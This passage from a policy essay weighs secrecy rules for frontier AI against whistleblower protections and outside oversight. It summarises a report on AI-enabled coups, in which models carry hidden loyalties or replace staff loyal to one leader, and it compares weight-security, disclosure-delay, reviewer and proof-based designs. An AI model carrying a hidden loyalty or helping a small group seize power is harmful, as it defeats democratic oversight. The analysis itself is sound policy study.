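Both accounts may be partly true. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so it is plausible that contact with METR was part of a safety researcher's work. But a researcher who is allowed to talk to an evaluator can still share something without permission. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and it also has an interest in what METR writes. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the policies and the messages.

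Classification would make such a dispute much riskier for the researchers. Sharing the wrong file with an uncleared evaluator could be a crime instead of a reason for dismissal. The researchers could also lose their clearances, and the courts would be unlikely to help them. They might also be unable to explain the disagreement in a public letter. Most colleagues watching this would reasonably keep quiet.

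Existing whistleblower protections would not help much. California's law protects staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to private evaluators such as METR. It also would not authorise anyone to give classified information to the attorney general. A secrecy law for AI would need to protect staff who report to someone who has a clearance and doesn't work for the programme.

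### A secret lead and the seizure of power

Secrecy could also do damage that no later investigation would repair. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a country.

Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed others. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and enough of them can refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check. The report describes three ways it could happen:

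- A head of government or a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one leader.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which other institutions, including the armed forces, would then adopt without knowing.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else could match.

Secrecy can keep parts of the government from learning what an AI model is able to do, which leaves them unable to prepare for it. It also makes a hidden loyalty in the model harder to find, because fewer people can examine it.

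A plot is less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, exposure within the year would be almost certain with 1,000 insiders and about 26% likely with 30. The true figures would differ because people influence each other. Compartmentation reduces the number of people who know enough to object, and replacing staff with obedient AI systems would reduce it further.

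The argument depends on AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and on a large lead. A lead of three to eight months over foreign rivals might not be enough, and the gaps between American companies are smaller. A group with a highly capable model would also still need weapons, computers and electricity, which other people control. A coup of this kind seems unlikely in the next year or two. But the harm would be enormous and perhaps permanent, so even a small probability deserves attention when Congress designs a secrecy law.

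Elected governments keep secrets lawfully, and voters generally want them to. Congress wrote the national security exemption into the freedom-of-information law. A secret test for hacking ability, created under a public statute and supervised by elected representatives, would be no less democratic than a secret submarine route. This defence of secrecy is strong for such a test but weak for the 2026 framework, because Congress authorised neither the framework nor its secrecy.

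Another reply is that companies already hide a great deal. An unelected chief executive may have a better model than any official has seen. Khan points out that under OpenAI's own proposal, a company would write its safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. She suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and having someone else settle disputes over redactions. A coup could also begin inside a company, a possibility that Forethought's report takes seriously. But a single classified programme would be better able to hide one because, unlike a company, it could have employees imprisoned for talking to a newspaper about its models, and it would have no competitors eager to learn its plans.

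Forethought's remedies require some secrecy. Laboratories need strong security because someone who could tamper freely with a model's training could insert a hidden loyalty. The report also recommends sharing information about models' abilities, giving several institutions access to those abilities, and auditing models for hidden loyalties. A law that protected weights but required disclosure of abilities to several independent bodies would fit that advice fairly well, unlike a law that classified everything.

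The best democratic argument for classification is that it could bring public officials into decisions that executives now make alone. OpenAI itself argues in its proposal that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should determine the rules. Cleared members of Congress could read the evidence that METR had to leave out of its report on Anthropic and ask why a company had kept a powerful model for its own use.

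Democratic control of classified AI research depends on who has a legal right to know about it. Public officials took part in decisions about frontier AI in 2026, but nearly all of them worked for the president. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to inform a congressional committee with members from both parties. Executive Order 14409 contains no such requirement, so a secrecy law that only built on it would increase the president's power over AI without giving Congress any more control.

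## Narrower forms of secrecy

A government can protect parts of AI research with measures that fall between a born-secret law and no secrecy. American scientists worked on a similar problem in the early 1980s, when officials wanted to keep university research from the Soviet Union. Several newer designs would hide one kind of AI information without restricting the rest.

### The Corson report

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) was the study behind the Reagan administration's policy on fundamental research. Most people call it the Corson report, after the panel's chairman, the physicist Dale Corson. The panel heard from both sides of the cryptography dispute, including Martin Hellman and Bobby Inman, who had by then moved from the NSA to the CIA. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, because controls would slow American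 science too.

The panel wanted no restrictions of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- it is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications;
- it has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and the research involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
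- the United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also be a source protects it equally well.

If China replaces the Soviet Union in the criteria, the weights of an unreleased frontier model probably meet all four for a few months, until Chinese models are as capable. The field moves quickly, a model that is good at hacking has direct military uses, a Chinese agency could run stolen weights as soon as it had the chips, and only the developer has a copy.

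A training method easily meets the second criterion, because it is a production technique. The last criterion is harder to meet, since an American laboratory usually can't know whether a Chinese one has already found the same method. Methods that work only in very large training runs have the best chance of qualifying.

A test result, such as a model's score on a hacking exercise, doesn't meet the criteria because a rival can't build anything with it. But a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to build a nuclear weapon wouldn't meet them either, since China already has nuclear weapons and would gain little. This is a gap in the criteria, which the panel wrote with a rival superpower in mind. The panel acknowledged that it had not studied the problem of poorer countries. Modern criteria would also need to cover information that could help a small group kill a great many people.

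If government-supported research met all four criteria and would clearly lead to military products soon, the National Academies panel thought the government should consider classifying it. For other research that met the criteria, the panel would allow only two restrictions, both in written agreements. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on a project it funded. It could also require authors to send a manuscript to the funding agency when they sent it to a publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted officials to keep a regular count of these restrictions.

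The government's list of militarily critical technologies had grown to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some of the people it was supposed to guide could not read it.

### Security standards for model weights

Weights come closest to meeting the panel's criteria, so one obvious design is to guard them well and leave research open. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked out what this would take in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The report's five security levels depend on whom a laboratory can probably keep out:

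1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who make a moderate effort;
3. criminal gangs and disloyal insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable states;
5. those states' top-priority operations.

A company can help protect a model's weights by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so a copy fills a terabyte. A server that writes 10,000 words a second sends out about 5 gigabytes a day. If the company blocks anything above that rate, a thief who controls that server needs more than six months to copy the model. A thief who controls 100 servers needs only about two days, so the company also has to watch for unusual traffic.

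No such limit can protect a training method that someone can explain in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's levels to training methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. The experts consulted for the report thought that even weak attackers could often exploit careless staff. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, limits on travel and remote work, and possibly government help. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, which would spare researchers most of these restrictions.

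This design has the most organised support of the four. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. The first edition of a technical standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in May 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked the White House for stronger protection of model weights, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

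Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill directing the NSA to write security guidance for advanced AI. The agency would have to give Congress two reports, each with a public version, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The House version, U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), covers training methods as well as model weights. It would also require the NSA to describe a hypothetical government project to build advanced AI in a highly secure setting. It does not authorise any regulation.

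Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, but a shorter provision with a similar purpose became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states. The law sets no deadline and lets the agency share the guidance in classified form, so a small developer might never see it. The NSA does not appear to have published any yet. Another section of the act may matter sooner because, according to Lawfare, it requires security standards for the Pentagon's use of AI that will become terms of the relevant contracts.

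For now, each company mostly decides how well to guard its own model weights, and it can keep them secret for as long as it likes. RAND has outlined four ways to enforce security standards, ranging from government rules for high-risk developers to self-regulation. A company could challenge a binding rule in court, or turn down a contract if it disliked the terms.

Good security can still fail if an authorised employee steals the weights, or if a rival trains its own model on the protected model's answers. It could also harm outside research, because some evaluators need to work directly with the weights and a laboratory at level 5 might not give them access.

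### Secrecy with a fixed end date

People who find flaws in software have long kept them secret temporarily. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the company responsible and agrees with it on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet that deadline, it usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.

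In June 2017 Google told Intel and other chipmakers about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's private data. The companies agreed to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but they moved the announcement up to 3 January after two other teams independently found Meltdown and outsiders began to guess the problem from unusual changes to the Linux operating system. The secret had lasted seven months, long enough to prepare many of the fixes. When companies run such a delay themselves, they can choose who hears first, and Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the government's computer emergency team before the announcement.

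An AI version could require a laboratory to send a sensitive finding to an agency before publishing it. The agency would have 30 days to request a delay of up to six months, and the laboratory could appeal to a judge at once. To get a longer delay, the agency would have to persuade the judge that a specific danger remains. If it did nothing, the laboratory could publish. Patent secrecy orders, by contrast, have no final end date.

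Six months of secrecy would cover much of the estimated American lead over Chinese laboratories. But a time limit suits flaws in ciphers and safeguards much better than training methods, because a deadline pressures someone to fix a flaw, and a training method is not a fault to be repaired. Nobody would have to publish when the legal secrecy ended, and a company could still keep its method as a trade secret.

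The Corson panel's 60-day review is an early example of a similar design, but the panel doubted that other fields could copy cryptography's voluntary review scheme. There seems to be no detailed proposal to apply fixed dates to AI training methods.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell companies about software flaws its agencies find. Agencies that keep a flaw secret for spying must reconsider every year, but they can keep it secret indefinitely. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would require the NSA to examine whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems, including ways to bypass their safeguards. The NSA would also have to tell Congress whether attackers' use of AI to find flaws faster has changed the case for disclosing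 them. If it has, agencies may be able to keep some flaws secret safely for only a few weeks instead of a year.

### Cleared reviewers who can publish their conclusions

Another design would keep the evidence secret but let outsiders with security clearances read it and tell the public what they concluded. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI already do something like this under contract, and the Drell panel did it for nuclear weapons. This design would add a legal right to publish.

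Suppose a reviewer finds that a classified model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a pathogen. The reviewer could publish that the danger is serious and the safeguards are too weak, without listing the steps. Officials would have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to remove specific details, and the published version would show where they did. An independent panel would settle disputes. The evidence could stay secret for as long as it was dangerous.

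Congress would have to establish this right by statute. A reviewer with a clearance has promised to protect secrets, and after *Snepp* the courts are likely to enforce that promise. Officials could also remove a troublesome reviewer by withdrawing the clearance, and after *Egan* the courts would probably not review the withdrawal. But *Egan* left room for Congress to provide otherwise, so the statute could give reviewers a fixed term and an independent appeal.

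The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed part of this design. Its bill would have the NSA offer university and private researchers a secure testing facility at a subsidised price. Researchers could test a company's model there before release if the company agreed. The NSA could limit what they published only as needed to protect classified information or the company's proprietary information.

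That is a good starting point, but companies can call almost anything about a model proprietary, and the bill provides no way to appeal the NSA's decision. It also directs the agency to use computing resources provided under a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Reviewers with full access but no right to publish would mostly inform the government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal examiners full access to companies' models and buildings, but it does not give them a right to publish. Even if they could publish, the public would have to trust reviewers whose evidence nobody else can check. The design fails if officials choose agreeable reviewers, or if so few people qualify that the reviewers all share the same blind spots.

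### Proofs that hide the method

The last design relies on zero-knowledge proofs. Google used this technique, though with an error, to withhold a quantum algorithm. Bischoff explains that any claim with a checkable proof can also have a zero-knowledge proof, and that many versions work through repeated questions.

A simple example is close to the identification method that the Patent Office briefly made secret in 1987. A company publishes two numbers, 3,233 and 2,197. It claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 2,197 when divided by 3,233. The secret is 123, because 123² is 15,129, or four times 3,233 plus 2,197. Each round has three steps:

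1. The company picks a random number, say 50, and sends the checker its square, 2,500.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks either for the random number or for the random number times the secret, keeping only the remainder after division by 3,233. The answers would be 50 or 2,917.
3. The checker squares the answer and takes the remainder again. This should give 2,500 in the first case. In the second it should give 2,866, which is also the remainder of 2,500 × 2,197.

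Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they pass each round half the time and pass 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts. The checker never learns the secret, because the company answers only one question in each round and then picks a new random number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone could find 123 by trial and error.

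An AI company could use a more elaborate proof to show that a particular set of weights had earned a given test score. It would first publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that it could not swap in another model later, and then prove that the model with that fingerprint had produced the answers. The weights would stay hidden indefinitely from everyone, including the government.

The main practical problem is how long the proofs take. In 2024, researchers needed nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, while the pass itself takes well under a second. At that speed, proving the results of 1,000 test questions with one-word answers would take about ten days. Newer proof systems are probably faster, but frontier models are much larger.

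A company can sometimes prove a result while keeping its method secret. If it could break RSA-2048, for example, it could publish the factors of a well-known challenge number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. Scientists used to claim discoveries in a similar way. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

Anyone can check such a proof, but nobody outside the company can use it to challenge the decision to hide the method. A valid proof can also mislead. It might show that a model gave safe answers to 1,000 questions, but not that the questions were good or that the model has no hidden loyalty. Rivals can also learn what is possible from the claim itself. Google supports the approach, at least in practice, but Bischoff points out that other scientists can't build on a method they can't see.

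### How the designs compare

The entries in this table are judgements, and there is too little experience with these designs to rank them. Software companies have used disclosure deadlines for decades, but never for AI training methods. No AI company appears to have shown publicly that it has reached level 5. Google's zero-knowledge proof was reportedly the first used to withhold a scientific method.

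| Design | Protection from theft | Protection from rediscovery | Outside research | Public knowledge | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards for weights | Potentially strong for weights, weaker for methods | None | Mostly unaffected, except for work that needs the weights | Unaffected | Low for guidance and contracts, higher for binding rules |
| Secrecy with a fixed end date | Some, but each person told adds a risk | None, though the delay may end before a rival catches up | Delayed by months | Delayed; a warning can come early | Low if authors agree; a compulsory delay is still a prior restraint |
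| Cleared reviewers | Depends on the secrecy around them; reviewers add a small risk | None | Possible for a few people, who can't share their evidence | Conclusions but not evidence | Low for people who volunteer |
| Cryptographic proofs | The proof leaks nothing if it works, but the company must still guard the method | None; the claim may help rivals | Others can check the result but not build on it | The result but not the method | Low if voluntary; a ban on publishing more would be a prior restraint |
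| Full born-secret rule | Strong on paper against leaks by staff, weak against copying from a model's answers | None abroad; at home, finders could not share what they found | Mostly impossible without a clearance | Very little | High |

A government could combine several of the narrower designs, for example by requiring level 4 security for weights, delaying the publication of cipher flaws and giving cleared reviewers access to both. But strong security and outside review would conflict. If a laboratory kept its weights in an isolated building, reviewers would have to work there, and the company or the government would decide who could enter.
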